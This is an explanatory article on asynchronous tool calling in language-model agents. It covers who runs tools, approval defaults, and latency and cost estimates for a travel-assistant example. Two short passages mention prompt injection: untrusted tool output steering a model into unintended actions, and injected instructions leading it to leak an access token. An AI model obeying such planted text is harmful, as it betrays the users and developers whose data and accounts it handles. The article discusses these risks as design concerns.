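# Asynchronous tool calling in language-model agents, and who is responsible for running the tools

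## What a tool call is, and what changes when the model does not wait

A large language model takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Producing these tokens is called decoding. By itself, a model cannot look up tonight's flight prices or charge a credit card. Tool calling, also known as function calling, lets it have other software do such things. The model writes a structured request, the software acts on it, and the outcome is added to the model's context, the text from which it decodes what comes next. A program that lets a model do this repeatedly during a task is usually called an agent.

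In ordinary tool calling, the model produces nothing between requesting a tool call and receiving the result. Asynchronous tool calling removes that pause. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the company's current models, the model can reason further, call other tools or answer the parts of a question that do not depend on the missing result while a tool runs.

In both forms, the model runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application, which is the developer's program around the model. The developer defines the available operations and their inputs and outputs, and the model's output determines when they are called and with what arguments. The provider, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, sits between the model and the application and serves the model over a network.

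### One call and its result

The application begins by describing its tools to the model. Each definition has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a list of arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing the structure of data. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the provider inserts these definitions into the model's instructions in a syntax the model was trained on, so every definition takes up context and adds to the bill. The code behind the tool stays with the developer, and the model receives only the tool's definition and, later, its output.

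Given a question about the weather in Lisbon and a suitable tool, the model writes a tool call. In the format of OpenAI's interface it looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_w1",
  "name": "get_weather",
  "arguments": "{\"city\": \"Lisbon\", \"date\": \"2026-11-12\"}"
}
```

So far this is only text. The application reads it, picks out the function that goes with the name, and starts the job, meaning the actual run of the tool: in this case a query to a weather service. When the job ends, the application sends back a tool result:

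```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_w1",
  "output": "{\"high_c\": 17, \"condition\": \"rain\"}"
}
```

The call ID, `call_w1`, ties the result to the call. This matters when two calls to the same tool are open at once, such as one for Lisbon and one for Porto, and the results come back in the wrong order. The developer decides what the result contains. OpenAI accepts JSON, plain text or an error code, and the model reads any of them as text.

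The model generates the arguments like any other text, so they can be malformed. OpenAI has a strict mode that makes them follow the schema, and it recommends always using it. Strict mode can ensure that the call names a city, but not that it's the city the traveller meant.

After the result comes the loop. The application makes a new request that carries the original messages, the model's call and the result, and the model responds either with an answer or with another call. It has to carry all this because a model keeps no memory of its own from one request to the next; in some interfaces the application can point to the stored previous response by its ID and spare itself the resending. Anthropic writes the procedure as a `while` loop: as long as the response gives "tool_use" as its reason for stopping, run the tools and continue. Any other reason ends the loop, whether the model has finished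 its answer, refused, or used up its allowance of tokens. Each turn of the loop costs at least one extra trip across the network, which for a trivial task can exceed the work itself. (With hosted tools such as web search, the provider runs the job on its own machines and the loop can turn without the application.)

### A travel assistant

Suppose someone in Manchester asks an assistant to arrange three days in Lisbon in November. The assistant has tools to search flights, search hotels, check the weather and make bookings. It also has to write a packing list, which needs no tool.

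The parts of this task depend on one another to different degrees. A passport and a phone charger belong on the packing list whatever the forecast, but whether to pack an umbrella depends on the weather. Comparing an early flight with an extra hotel night requires the results of both searches. Booking depends on nearly everything else, including the traveller's consent. The parts also take different amounts of time. A flight search may have to query several airlines, while a weather lookup is usually quick.

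These steps differ most in their side effects, which are the changes a tool makes in the world. A search changes nothing, so if the application runs one twice by accident, it wastes a few seconds and perhaps a small fee. The booking is the only step here with a costly side effect, because it charges a card, and running it twice would book and charge for a second holiday.

OpenAI's *Async tool calling* demonstrates asynchronous calling with a smaller task similar to this one. A program has the model start a weather lookup for Paris and, without waiting for the result, list three essentials for any city trip. The program also instructs the model never to invent the weather.

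### Synchronous, parallel, asynchronous and background

Developers use overlapping terms for four different arrangements. The first three concern the model and its tools, while the fourth, background mode, concerns the application and the model. Background mode comes up in the same discussions mainly because people also call it asynchronous.

| Arrangement | What the model does after writing a call | What it needs before it continues |
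|---|---|---|
| Synchronous call | Stops | The result of that call |
| Parallel calls | Writes further calls in the same response, then stops | The results of all of them |
| Asynchronous call | Goes on working | Nothing, until it reaches a step that depends on the result |
| Background mode | Whatever the kind of call requires | The same; the setting only frees the application from holding a connection open |

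With synchronous calls, the travel assistant searches for flights, then searches for hotels, then checks the weather, waiting for each result before it continues. Its total waiting time is the sum of the three waits, and it can start on the packing list only after the last one. Gim, Lee and Zhong (2024) point out in *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* that the model doesn't decode while a tool is running.

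Parallel calls shorten the wait. The model writes all three searches in one response, and if the application runs them at the same time, the wait lasts about as long as the slowest search. But "parallel" describes only how the model issues the calls. An application that processes them in a plain loop, as OpenAI's sample code for function calling does, still runs them one after another. Even when the searches overlap, the application holds the early results until the last one arrives. The forecast may come back in a second, but the model can't start the packing list until the flight search finishes.

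To issue calls in parallel, the model also has to have the whole batch ready in advance, which some tasks do not allow. Gim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether the mathematician Leonhard Euler is among their academic ancestors. The model has a tool that returns the doctoral advisers of any named person, so each answer produces new names to look up. If the model works in batches, it has to wait for the slowest lookup in each generation before it can start on the next. With asynchronous calls, it can follow each branch of the family tree as soon as that branch has an answer.

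The asynchronous travel assistant starts its three searches and, without waiting for results, adds the passport and the charger to the list. When the forecast arrives, it adds the umbrella. The flight search may still be a pending call, meaning that its result has not yet reached the model, and until it does the model has no basis for any statement about fares. Once the model runs out of work that doesn't depend on pending results, it has to wait like any other model. An asynchronous call lets it work during part or, with luck, all of the flight search, but the search itself takes just as long. The assistant can also issue all three asynchronous searches as a batch and then carry on.

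OpenAI offers background mode for long responses, because reasoning models can take several minutes on a hard problem and a connection may time out or drop in that time. The developer sets `background` to true, and the provider generates the whole response on its side. The application checks every few seconds whether the status is still "queued" or "in progress", and can do other work between checks. The travel assistant's website therefore doesn't need to keep a connection open while the model generates its response, but the model itself still has to wait for the flight search.

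### Why threads in the application are not enough

The model stays idle during the flight search even if the application runs the search in the background, as programmers have been able to do for decades. Handing the search to a separate thread is still worth doing, because the application can keep its screen responsive and serve a hundred other travellers in the meantime.

A model generates output only in response to a request, and its last response ended with the tool call. For the model to continue before the tool finishes, the application must send a new request in which the call has no result. Many interfaces have not accepted such a request. Soon after August 2025, OpenAI's *Developer notes on the Realtime API* reported that the Responses API, the company's general interface to its models, required a function result immediately after the function call. Even an application that ran its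 tools asynchronously could not send a valid request until the tool finished, unless it made up a placeholder result.

So the interface has to accept an unanswered call, and the model must also be able to cope with one. OpenAI's Realtime API, its interface for spoken conversation, let a session continue with a call pending, but OpenAI reported that the model sometimes hallucinated the missing result. OpenAI's remedy was to put placeholder text where the result would go, with wording tuned by experiment, so that a user who asks too early hears that the assistant is still waiting. An invented fare is worse for the traveller than silence because it could lead to a booking.

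OpenAI's Paris demonstration shows both parts of the arrangement in a few dozen lines. The program passes the weather lookup to a Python thread pool, which is ordinary asynchronous code. One setting in the tool definition, `async: true`, changes the model's behaviour. If a call comes back without that mark, the program runs the lookup immediately and returns the result before doing anything else.

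The opposite mistake is also possible. If an application receives an asynchronous call and a finished packing list in the same response but withholds the list until the weather job ends, the traveller gains nothing, even though the model did not wait for the weather result.

### From function calling to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI added function calling to its API on 13 June 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo that had been further trained to detect when a prompt called for a function and to respond with JSON that fitted the function's description. Willison, in *OpenAI*, described the feature as in effect an implementation of ReAct, an earlier scheme that uses the synchronous loop, with the model alternating between reasoning and acting. OpenAI also warned that untrusted text in a tool's output could instruct a model to take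 unintended actions. It advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world impact, such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. The travel assistant's booking step would therefore have needed confirmation under the original guidance.

The first attempts to reduce waiting kept the model synchronous but let it submit more calls each time it stopped. Gim, Lee and Zhong, at Yale, date several of these attempts to 2023. ReWOO, a plan-first method, separated the model's reasoning from its observation of results so that several calls could run as one. LLMCompiler had the model bundle calls that could run at the same time and passed the bundle to a compiler to schedule. OpenAI introduced parallel function calling the same year. These methods reduce the number of stops, and may be enough for a developer who knows all the calls at the outset. But the model still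 idles while each batch runs. To address this, Gim, Lee and Zhong presented AsyncLM in December 2024, a research system that inserts results into the model's text during decoding.

Voice products adopted asynchronous tool calling in 2025. When a voice model has to wait for a tool, the user waits in silence, as Google's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* describes. In May of that year, Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues announced in *Gemini API I/O updates* (2025) that developers could mark a function as non-blocking in the Live API, Google's interface for live conversation. Non-blocking calls have since become the default there. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production voice agents* (2025) announced a voice model that could continue a conversation during a long function call without any change to the developer's code. OpenAI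 added asynchronous tool calling to the Responses API, its general interface, on 3 September 2026, the day GPT-6 Astra was released, according to its *Changelog*. The feature works only with that model and later ones. The division of labour is the same as in 2023. OpenAI states that the application still executes the tool, and that the feature neither moves the work to OpenAI's machines nor manages the background jobs.

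## Deciding who runs each tool

An application can run some tools itself and leave others to outside companies. The travel assistant's developer could have the application run its own flight search, leave web searches to the provider, and reach a hotel chain through a server that the chain operates. The developer could also let the provider run the whole loop. Each choice affects which company handles duties such as checking arguments, guarding passwords and stopping a call that has gone wrong. It also affects whether the model can work while the tool runs, because OpenAI's asynchronous calling covers only tools that the application runs.

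### One hotel search, run five ways

A model might call a tool to search for hotels in Lisbon for three nights in November, under 150 euros a night. If the search is a client tool, the application receives the call as text and runs the search itself. It checks the dates, adds its own key for the hotel service, sends the query and handles any failure. Under Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application reports a failure to the model as a result marked `is_error`. It can report a missing argument the same way, and the model will then retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. The model's provider receives the arguments and the result, because both pass through the model's context, but it never receives the key.

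Developers can design their own client tools or, for a few common jobs such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a browser, use definitions published by Anthropic. In either case, the application runs the tool. Anthropic trained its models on thousands of successful runs with these exact definitions, and says the models call these tools more reliably than custom equivalents.

With a hosted tool, the provider does nearly all of this work instead of the application. For example, the developer turns on web search in the request, and the provider runs the query and handles errors such as an exceeded rate limit. Anthropic hosts web search, web fetch, code execution and a search over tool definitions. The developer controls these tools through settings chosen before the call. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes lists of allowed or blocked web domains, and a `max_uses` setting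 caps the number of searches.

The hotel chain might also offer the search itself through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which servers describe their tools and run them for AI applications. Either the application or the provider can then call the chain's server. With OpenAI's MCP tool, the company's API fetches the server's list of tools, sends the model's call to the server and puts the output in the model's context. (Anthropic's *MCP connector* does the same.) The application obtains an access token for the server and sends it with every request to OpenAI, which does not store it. By default, OpenAI asks for approval of each call before sending any data to the server.

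The traveller's dates and budget now reach a third company with its own terms. If a European customer has arranged for OpenAI to keep its data in Europe, that arrangement no longer applies once the data leaves for the server. The specification's November 2025 revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), requires the host to get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server. When the provider makes the connection, usually only the application interacts with the user, so in practice the application has to ask for consent. The chain has some control too, because under the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may limit the tools it lists to those the caller's credentials permit.

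A managed agent service runs the loop as well as the tools. The developer describes the task, the tools and the limits, and the service calls the model, runs commands in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and recovers from failures. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes one such service, Claude Managed Agents. The service keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox, where a proxy fetches them on demand, and logs every model call, tool call and result. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes a similar division, in which OpenAI manages sessions and recovery while the application provides tools and chooses where they run. With the custom tools described in Anthropic's *Tools*, the application still runs the tool and returns the result, so the developer could keep the hotel search while the service reads web pages and writes the itinerary.

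In the last arrangement, the model writes a program that calls the hotel search. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that the provider runs the model's Python script in a sandboxed container. When the script reaches the hotel search, it pauses, and the application receives an ordinary tool call with a field that identifies the script. The application runs the search and returns the result to the script, so the result stays out of the model's context. A script could look up forty hotels, drop those over budget and pass only three to the model. The script waits about four minutes for each result before it gets a timeout error. The model then typically retries the call, although the first job may still be running in the application.

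The table gives the duties as Anthropic and OpenAI arrange them. The developer pays in every case, so the last row shows what for.

| Duty | Client tool | Hosted tool | MCP server called by the provider | Managed agent's built-in tools | Model-written code that calls client tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking arguments | Application | Provider | Third party; also the application if it reviews calls | Provider | Application, without help from strict mode |
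| Holding credentials | Application | Provider | Application, which sends a token with each request | Provider's vault | Application |
| Refusing a call | Application | Provider; the developer only through limits set beforehand | Application, if approval is on; third party | Provider or application, depending on the policy | Application |
| Seeing the data | Application and provider | Provider, then application | Provider, third party and application | Provider, which stores the session | Application and provider; the model sees only the script's output |
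| Retrying | Application; the model corrects invalid calls | Provider | Model or application, after an error | Provider | The script or the model |
| Cancelling | Application | Provider | Provider, through the protocol's cancellation feature | Application, by interrupting the session | Application |
| Logging | Application | Provider lists calls and results in the response | OpenAI for 30 days if storage is on; third party by its own rules | Provider | Application |
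| Paying | Tokens, plus whatever the tool costs to run | Tokens and the provider's tool rates | Tokens only at OpenAI; the third party may charge separately | Tokens, tools and hosted sandboxes | Code execution, tokens and whatever the tool costs to run |

### How Anthropic passes control back and forth

Unlike a client call, a hosted call usually doesn't end the response. The result follows the call in the same response, and the tool has normally finished running by the time the application sees either. A single request can cover several searches, with the model reading each result before deciding whether to search again. This saves round trips between the application and the provider, but the model still waits for every search, so a hosted call is no more asynchronous than an ordinary client call.

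Anthropic limits the hosted loop to ten iterations per request by default, according to its *Stop reasons and fallback*. When the loop reaches that limit, the API returns an unfinished response with the stop reason "pause_turn". To resume, the application sends the response back unchanged, with the same tools and no new user message. If the tools ran in a container, the application must also send the container's ID, or the next request will start a fresh container without the earlier files. The turn can pause again, so Anthropic advises capping the number of continuations. A loop that continues only on "tool_use" would treat a paused turn as finished and show the user incomplete search results.

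Turns that mix hosted and client tools are more awkward. Suppose the model makes two parallel calls, one for a hosted fetch of a hotel's web page and one for a flight search that the application runs. Anthropic returns both calls immediately without starting the fetch, which the application can tell only from the hosted call's missing result. The application runs the flight search and sends back its result, then Anthropic runs the fetch and lets the model continue. If the flight search takes twenty seconds and the fetch takes four, the traveller waits twenty-four seconds, whereas two client tools running together would have taken twenty. The calls also run one after the other in Anthropic's own example, although the model writes that it will fetch an article and check a computer "at the same time".

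The follow-up request after a mixed turn can also fail if the application puts text after the tool results, because the text would close the model's turn while the hosted tool is still waiting. It also fails if the application has dropped the waiting tool from its tool list. After ordinary client calls, text after the results is allowed, but Anthropic advises against it because the model can pick up the pattern and end its turns early. An application that always returns the results alone and leaves the tool list unchanged can handle mixed turns without detecting them.

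### Asynchronous calls stay with the application

OpenAI's `async` setting applies to functions and custom tools that the application runs. It doesn't apply to hosted tools, and OpenAI tells developers not to configure it for tools called from model-written code. Since OpenAI doesn't manage the jobs, the application has to start each one, track which call it answers and determine when to stop waiting for it.

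This matters to a developer who wants the packing list to grow while a web search runs. OpenAI's hosted search can't be asynchronous, so the developer would have to put another search service behind a function and mark that function asynchronous. They would also have to manage an API key, handle errors and pay a separate bill, none of which the hosted search requires. The extra work is hardly worth it for a search that takes two seconds.

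A tool call can still be synchronous when the application runs the tool. In Google Cloud's *Client function tools*, the client always runs the tool, and the session on Google's side blocks until the client responds. A developer therefore has to check separately who runs a tool and whether the model waits for the result.

### The claim that the model only asks

Developers often hear that the model only requests a tool call and the application decides whether to run it. Spring's *Tool Calling*, the guide for a widely used Java framework, states that the application owns the tool-calling logic and that the model never gets direct access to the systems behind the tools, and it calls this critical for security. The claim is correct when the application runs the tools, and this arrangement gives developers some protection. If an application has no payment tool, no prompt can make it pay through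 one. The developer can also add a check in the code between the arrival of the call and the start of the job.

Often, nobody decides whether an individual call should run. In Spring's default arrangement, a component runs every call the model makes, returns the results, and repeats until the model stops calling tools. The developer decides only once, by registering the tools. Spring warns that developers should usually add destructive tools only to the requests that need them, and it lets them turn off the automatic loop for cases such as outside approval. By contrast, OpenAI's Paris demonstration checks each call and raises an error unless it is exactly a weather lookup for Paris, though few production systems could list their acceptable calls so narrowly.

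An application can even pass a call to the wrong tool. Spring's loop treats local tools and MCP tools alike. Spring's main client rejects a request in which two tools share a name, but its lower-level interface doesn't. That interface runs the first tool in the list with a matching name, with no error or log entry. A remote server's tool could therefore run in place of a trusted local one. The application would still have handled the call, as the claim says, but nobody at the developer's company would have chosen the tool that ran.

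The claim is weaker still for hosted tools, because the application usually learns of a call after the provider has run it. In a managed agent, who decides whether a call runs depends on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, the built-in tools, including shell commands, run automatically by default, while tools from MCP servers wait for approval. Under a third setting, `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each call, and the application can't override a denial.

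Approval defaults can differ even within one company. OpenAI's general interface asks for approval before an MCP call by default, but its library for building agents sets approval for hosted MCP calls to "never" by default, according to the library's guide, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. A developer who relied on the general interface's default and then moved to the library could lose the approval step without noticing.

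When a model writes code that calls tools, a single request to run a script can lead to fifty tool calls. The application can refuse any of them, so it still formally decides which calls run. But the intermediate results never enter the model's context, so the model can't stop the script if, for example, a hotel's reply looks wrong. Only checks in the script or the application can catch the error.

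A developer can find out who controls a tool by checking who could have stopped a recent call before it ran. If the call was to a client tool in an automatic loop, there may well have been nobody who could stop it.

### Reasons to keep a tool, and reasons to hand it over

The best reason to run a tool in the application is that the application has information the provider lacks, such as the traveller's spending limit, whether the traveller has already paid a deposit, and how to reach the traveller with a question. Some tools also can't easily run outside the application. Google Cloud's examples are reading a phone's battery level, opening a screen in an app and calling a service that only the client can reach.

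Rules on data handling can also determine who runs a tool. Anthropic's basic web search and web fetch qualify for zero data retention, an arrangement for customers who don't want the provider to store their data. Later versions, which run code to filter the results, don't qualify unless the developer turns the filtering off. Managed agents don't qualify either, except in their self-hosted form, because their transcripts persist until someone deletes them. With a client tool, the provider still receives any result sent to the model, but the application can first remove sensitive details such as a passport number.

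The case for hosted tools is strongest when the model runs code or shell commands, because someone has to isolate that code and a small team may do it badly. Anthropic points out that when an agent runs in one container, the code the model writes is in the same place as the credentials. A prompt injection (instructions to the model placed in a web page or tool result) could then lead the model to leak an access token. Keeping credentials in a separate vault reduces that risk. For plain web searches, hosted tools have the smaller but still useful benefit of fewer network trips and no search code to maintain.

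Anthropic also reports that, in its own tests of Managed Agents, starting the model before the sandbox was ready cut the time to the first token by roughly 60 per cent in the median case and by over 90 per cent in the slowest cases. The baseline was a design that starts a container for every session. A travel assistant whose client tools only send queries to hotel and airline services starts no container, so it is unlikely to get the same gain.

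Upkeep is a better argument for a managed loop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to rush its work as it neared the end of its context, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness, the program that drives the loop. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rush, so the resets added overhead with no benefit. Developers who build their own harness have to discover for each new model which workarounds it needs. Using a managed harness spares them this work, but their agent's behaviour may change when the provider changes the harness.

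The benefit of model-written code depends on the task. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, it reduced billed input tokens by 38 per cent on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, whose airline, retail and telecom tasks need only one or two sequential calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8 per cent. The travel assistant's three searches look more like the τ²-bench tasks, unless it starts comparing dozens of hotels.

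The developer can also run the loop and the tools in different places. Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes keep commands, files and network traffic inside the customer's environment while Anthropic runs the loop. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* describes the reverse, in which the application runs the harness and a sandbox does the computing. For MCP servers, OpenAI's *MCP connections* says the developer can choose whether the connection starts from OpenAI or from the session's own environment. A company that can't let files leave its network therefore doesn't have to build its own loop if it can accept sending the model's context to the provider.

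### A procedure for choosing

It is easiest to decide tool by tool and leave the loop until last.

1. Give the application every tool that spends money, changes records or sends messages in someone's name. The travel assistant's booking tool belongs here. If the hotel chain takes bookings only through its MCP server, the application can call that server itself or require approval for each call.
2. Check where the tool has to run. Data on the traveller's phone calls for a client tool. For a server behind a company firewall, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tunnels that let their services reach it without opening it to the public internet.
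3. Compare the data the tool handles with the retention terms of everyone who will receive it, including any third party.
4. Work out whether the model has anything useful to do while the tool runs. If it does, and the model is OpenAI's, the tool has to be a client tool. A slow flight search may justify this. A quick weather lookup probably doesn't.
5. Use hosted tools for the remaining lookups of public information. Before release, test a turn that pauses and a turn that mixes hosted and client tools.
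6. For an outside service, use the server that the service's own operator runs, as OpenAI recommends with Stripe's payment server as its example, and import only the tools the assistant needs.
7. Try model-written code if many calls return data that a short program could filter, and compare the billed tokens with and without it.
8. Consider a managed loop if runs last for hours or have to survive interruptions. Set the approval policy for each tool explicitly, even where the default looks right.

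## Working out whether background running saves time

Before changing any code, a developer can estimate how much time asynchronous calls would save. The estimate requires knowing, for each tool, how long the model takes to write the call and how long the tool takes to run. Both times are usually available from logs.

### Formulas for independent calls

Let G be the time to write a call and E the time to run it. For calls that don't depend on one another, Gim and colleagues give these totals:

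$$L_{\text{sync}} = \sum G + \sum E$$

$$L_{\text{parallel}} = \sum G + \max E$$

$$L_{\text{async}} = \max_{f}\,(W_f + E_f)$$

Here W_f is the writing time up to and including call f. Each asynchronous job starts as soon as its call is written, so the asynchronous total is the time at which the last job finishes.

Ignoring overheads, the asynchronous total can't exceed the parallel one, because the model finishes writing each call no later than it finishes the whole batch, and each job runs no longer than the longest job. With a single call, all three formulas give G + E.

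Suppose the travel assistant takes 1 second to write each call, and the flight search runs for 8 seconds, the hotel search for 5 and the weather lookup for 1. Synchronous calls take 3 + 14 = 17 seconds and parallel calls take 3 + 8 = 11. If the model writes the asynchronous calls with the longest job first, the weather lookup finishes at 4 seconds, the hotel search at 7 and the flight search at 9, for a total of 9 seconds. With the shortest job first, the flight search starts at 3 seconds and finishes at 11, the same total as parallel calls.

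Gim and colleagues prove that longest-first is the best order for independent calls. If a short call comes immediately before a long one, swapping them lets the long call start earlier. The short call now starts second, but it still finishes before the long call would have finished in the old order, so the swap never increases the total time. To use this order, the model needs estimates of how long each tool takes. Gim and colleagues put these in the prompt, and a developer could put them in the tool descriptions.

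Gim and colleagues also estimate that, with many calls, asynchronous calling is faster than synchronous calling by a factor of about 1 + (average E / average G). For the travel assistant this gives 5.7, but the real factor is 17/9, or about 1.9. The formula assumes that the total writing time is much longer than any one job, which would take more searches than most travellers need. With 33 copies of each search, 99 in total, the factor would be about 5.6.

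### Adding work that needs no tool

The assistant also has to write a packing list, which takes 6 seconds, and a final answer, which takes 2. Synchronous calling now takes 25 seconds and parallel calling takes 19. With asynchronous calls, the model writes the three calls by second 3 and the packing list by second 9, just as the flight search finishes. It then writes the answer, for a total of 11 seconds.

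*Concurrency without Model Changes* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) separates the time saved by running tools at the same time as each other from the time saved by running them while the model writes. Of the 14 seconds saved here, 6 come from the first source and 8 from the second. Ordinary parallel calls already save the 6 seconds, so asynchronous calling adds only the other 8.

Slower tools don't increase the 8-second saving. If the flight search takes 30 seconds, parallel calling takes 41 seconds and asynchronous calling takes 33. The saving is still 8 seconds because the model runs out of things to write long before the search ends. Feng and colleagues saw the same pattern when they lengthened an artificial delay in every tool. The saving from overlapping writing with tools came first and then began to level off, while the saving from running tools together kept growing.

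Asynchronous calling saves less time when the model generates text faster. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* reports an increase in generation speed from 65 to nearly 1,000 tokens per second. At the faster speed, the travel assistant's 11 seconds of writing would take about 0.7 seconds. Parallel calling would then take about 8.7 seconds and asynchronous calling about 8.2, a difference few travellers would notice.

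The 11-second total also assumes that the application starts each job while the model is still writing. To do that, it has to stream the response and start each job once its call is complete, as OpenAI advises for starting jobs earlier. If it waits for the whole response, the calls and the packing list arrive together at 9 seconds, the flight search runs until 17, and the answer ends at 19. That is no faster than parallel calling, although the traveller sees the packing list sooner. OpenAI's Paris demonstration doesn't stream, so the model finishes writing its three essentials before the weather lookup starts.

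Streaming helps parallel calls too. An application that starts each job as its call arrives could finish the three searches in 9 seconds instead of 11. The model would still stop after the batch as usual, and the whole task would take 17 seconds.

### When one search depends on another

Now suppose the hotel search needs the flight result, because the arrival date depends on which flight is cheapest. The asynchronous schedule becomes:

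- 0–1 s: the model writes the flight call, and the search runs until 9 s.
- 1–8 s: it writes the weather call and the packing list, then has nothing to do for a second.
- 9–10 s: it reads the flight result and writes the hotel call, and that search runs until 15 s.
- 15–17 s: it writes the final answer.

Parallel calling is now barely better than synchronous calling, because the two long searches can't overlap.

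| Task | Synchronous | Parallel | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent searches | 17 s | 11 s | 9 s |
| With packing list and final answer | 25 s | 19 s | 11 s |
| The same, with hotels dependent on flights | 25 s | 24 s | 17 s |

Asynchronous calling therefore still has an advantage when the tools depend on one another, as long as the model has other work to do while they run.

Feng and colleagues' AsyncFC is a layer between the model and its tools that makes ordinary calls asynchronous. They give a ceiling on its speedup over synchronous calling:

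$$R = \frac{T_{\text{LLM}} + T_{\text{tool}}}{\max(T_{\text{LLM}}, T_{\text{cp}})}$$

T_LLM is the model's total writing time, T_tool is the total running time of the tools, and T_cp is the tool time on the longest chain of dependent calls. When the searches are independent, T_LLM is 11 seconds and T_cp is 8, so the ideal time is 11 seconds. The schedule achieves this time because the model never stops writing. When hotels depend on flights, T_cp rises to 8 + 5 = 13 seconds, so the ideal time is 13 seconds and R is 25/13, or 1.9. The real schedule takes 17 seconds, a speedup of only 1.5.

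The missing 4 seconds are time spent on writing that can't overlap with the tools on the chain. The model has to write the flight call before the chain starts (1 second), the hotel call in the middle (1 second) and the answer at the end (2 seconds). The ceiling assumes that all of this writing happens while tools are running. It is a correct upper limit, but a model that has to read one result before writing the next call can't reach it. A developer can get a realistic estimate by finding the longest chain of writing and running steps and adding up their times, which gives 1 + 8 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 17 seconds.

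AsyncFC can recover one of those seconds in some cases. It gives the model a future, a placeholder for a later result, which the model can use as an argument in another call. If the hotel search needs only the arrival date from a flight search that returns a single flight, the model can write the hotel call before the flight search finishes, with a placeholder for the date. The software starts the hotel search when the date arrives, and the task takes 16 seconds. If the model has to compare several flights and choose one, it still has to read the results before writing the hotel call.

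Longest-first can also be the wrong order when some calls depend on others. Suppose the 8-second flight search needs an airport code from a 1-second lookup, while the 5-second hotel search doesn't depend on either. Longest-first starts with the hotel search, because the flight search isn't ready yet, and the three jobs finish after 12 seconds. Starting with the airport lookup takes 11. Gim and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best order in general is a hard scheduling problem. In their test with dependent calls, longest-first was still 8 per cent faster on average than a random choice, so it is a reasonable default when the whole task isn't known in advance.

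### Delays and charges the formulas omit

Each time the application returns results in a new request, the model takes time to begin its next response. Gim and colleagues measured this delay with a version of their system that used OpenAI's ordinary interface and made a new request whenever a job finished. With GPT-4o, the average delay before the first token was 310 milliseconds, nearly three times as long as the average job in their benchmark, and this version took 1.5 times as long as parallel calling. With a small model on a local machine, the delay was 59 milliseconds, and the same method was slightly faster than parallel calling.

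Long conversations make the delay worse. Epoch AI found that for GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the time to the first token grows more than proportionally with prompt length. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* reports that keeping a connection open speeds up runs with 20 or more tool calls by up to roughly 40 per cent, but synchronous agents can do this too, so it isn't an argument for asynchronous calling.

Asynchronous calling doesn't always need more responses than parallel calling. In the independent travel example, all three results are ready when the model finishes the packing list, so the application can return them together in a second request. That takes two responses, the same number as parallel calling. The delays add up if the application instead sends each result in its own request and waits for the model to respond.

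Requests to wait can also add delay. In AsyncFC, a result that arrives just after the model begins a response can't enter the context until the next response. If the model needs that result, it has to start writing a request to wait, even though the result has already arrived. AsyncFC cuts the request off as soon as it recognises the tool's name, but the delay before the response's first token remains.

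The extra tokens themselves add little time. Gim and colleagues' system added about 20 tokens per task in their multi-step test, mostly labels that tie results to calls, and these took about 90 milliseconds on a small model.

Re-reading the context is more expensive. OpenAI charges again for all earlier input tokens with every response in a chain, even when the application refers to the previous response by its ID. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With a context of 50,000 tokens, the input for one extra response costs 50 cents without caching and 5 cents with it, and 5 cents is also the price of 1,000 output tokens.

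The cached price is available for at least 30 minutes by default, which is long enough for a flight search. For longer jobs, OpenAI offers a 12-hour minimum at twice the price for storing the context. With a single long wait, the total is $1.30 for the 12-hour option, including the later read, and $1.25 for the default, including storing the 50,000 tokens again after they expire. The 12-hour option becomes cheaper with the second long wait. Neither option guarantees a faster response.

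### The cost of keeping the context ready

A model stores intermediate results for every token in its context in a key-value (KV) cache, so that it does not have to process the whole context again for each new token. The cache takes up scarce memory on the graphics processor (GPU). Jaiswal, Franke and colleagues (2026) calculate in *TripleKV* that a 50,000-token context takes 4.6 GiB for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model. The NVIDIA H100 they used has about 32 GiB left for caches once the model is loaded, enough for only six such contexts. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 134 GB per task for a larger model, GLM-4.7.

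When a model stops to wait for a tool, the company running it can keep the cache on the GPU, swap it out to slower memory, or delete it and recompute it later. Gim and colleagues propose keeping the cache if swapping and recomputing would both take longer than the expected wait, and otherwise using whichever of those two is faster. Recomputing time grows with the square of the context's length, while swapping time grows linearly, so recomputing suits only short contexts. In their example, with 300 tokens and a wait of 100 milliseconds, recomputing is better for a model with 1 billion parameters and swapping is better for one with 3 billion.

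The rule leaves out other users of the same GPU. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuum*, point out that a returning agent may have to queue for memory even if its cache could reload instantly, and that this can happen after every tool call. Their system keeps the cache on the GPU for a limited time, weighing the likely reloading and queueing time against the memory the cache would occupy. The limit matters because some tool calls take far longer than the rest. The slowest tenth of page fetches accounted for 52.5 per cent of all fetching time.

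Jaiswal and colleagues argue against keeping idle caches on the GPU, because other agents then have to wait for the space. Their system moves each cache from disk to the machine's main memory shortly before the tool is due to finish. They report that this cut the share of requests held up by disk reads from 45–76 per cent to under 10 per cent. Each team tested its own system with different tools. Li and colleagues' tools took one or two seconds on average, while typical waits in Jaiswal and colleagues' tests reached 10 seconds. Keeping an idle cache on the GPU makes more sense for a 1-second weather lookup than for a slow search.

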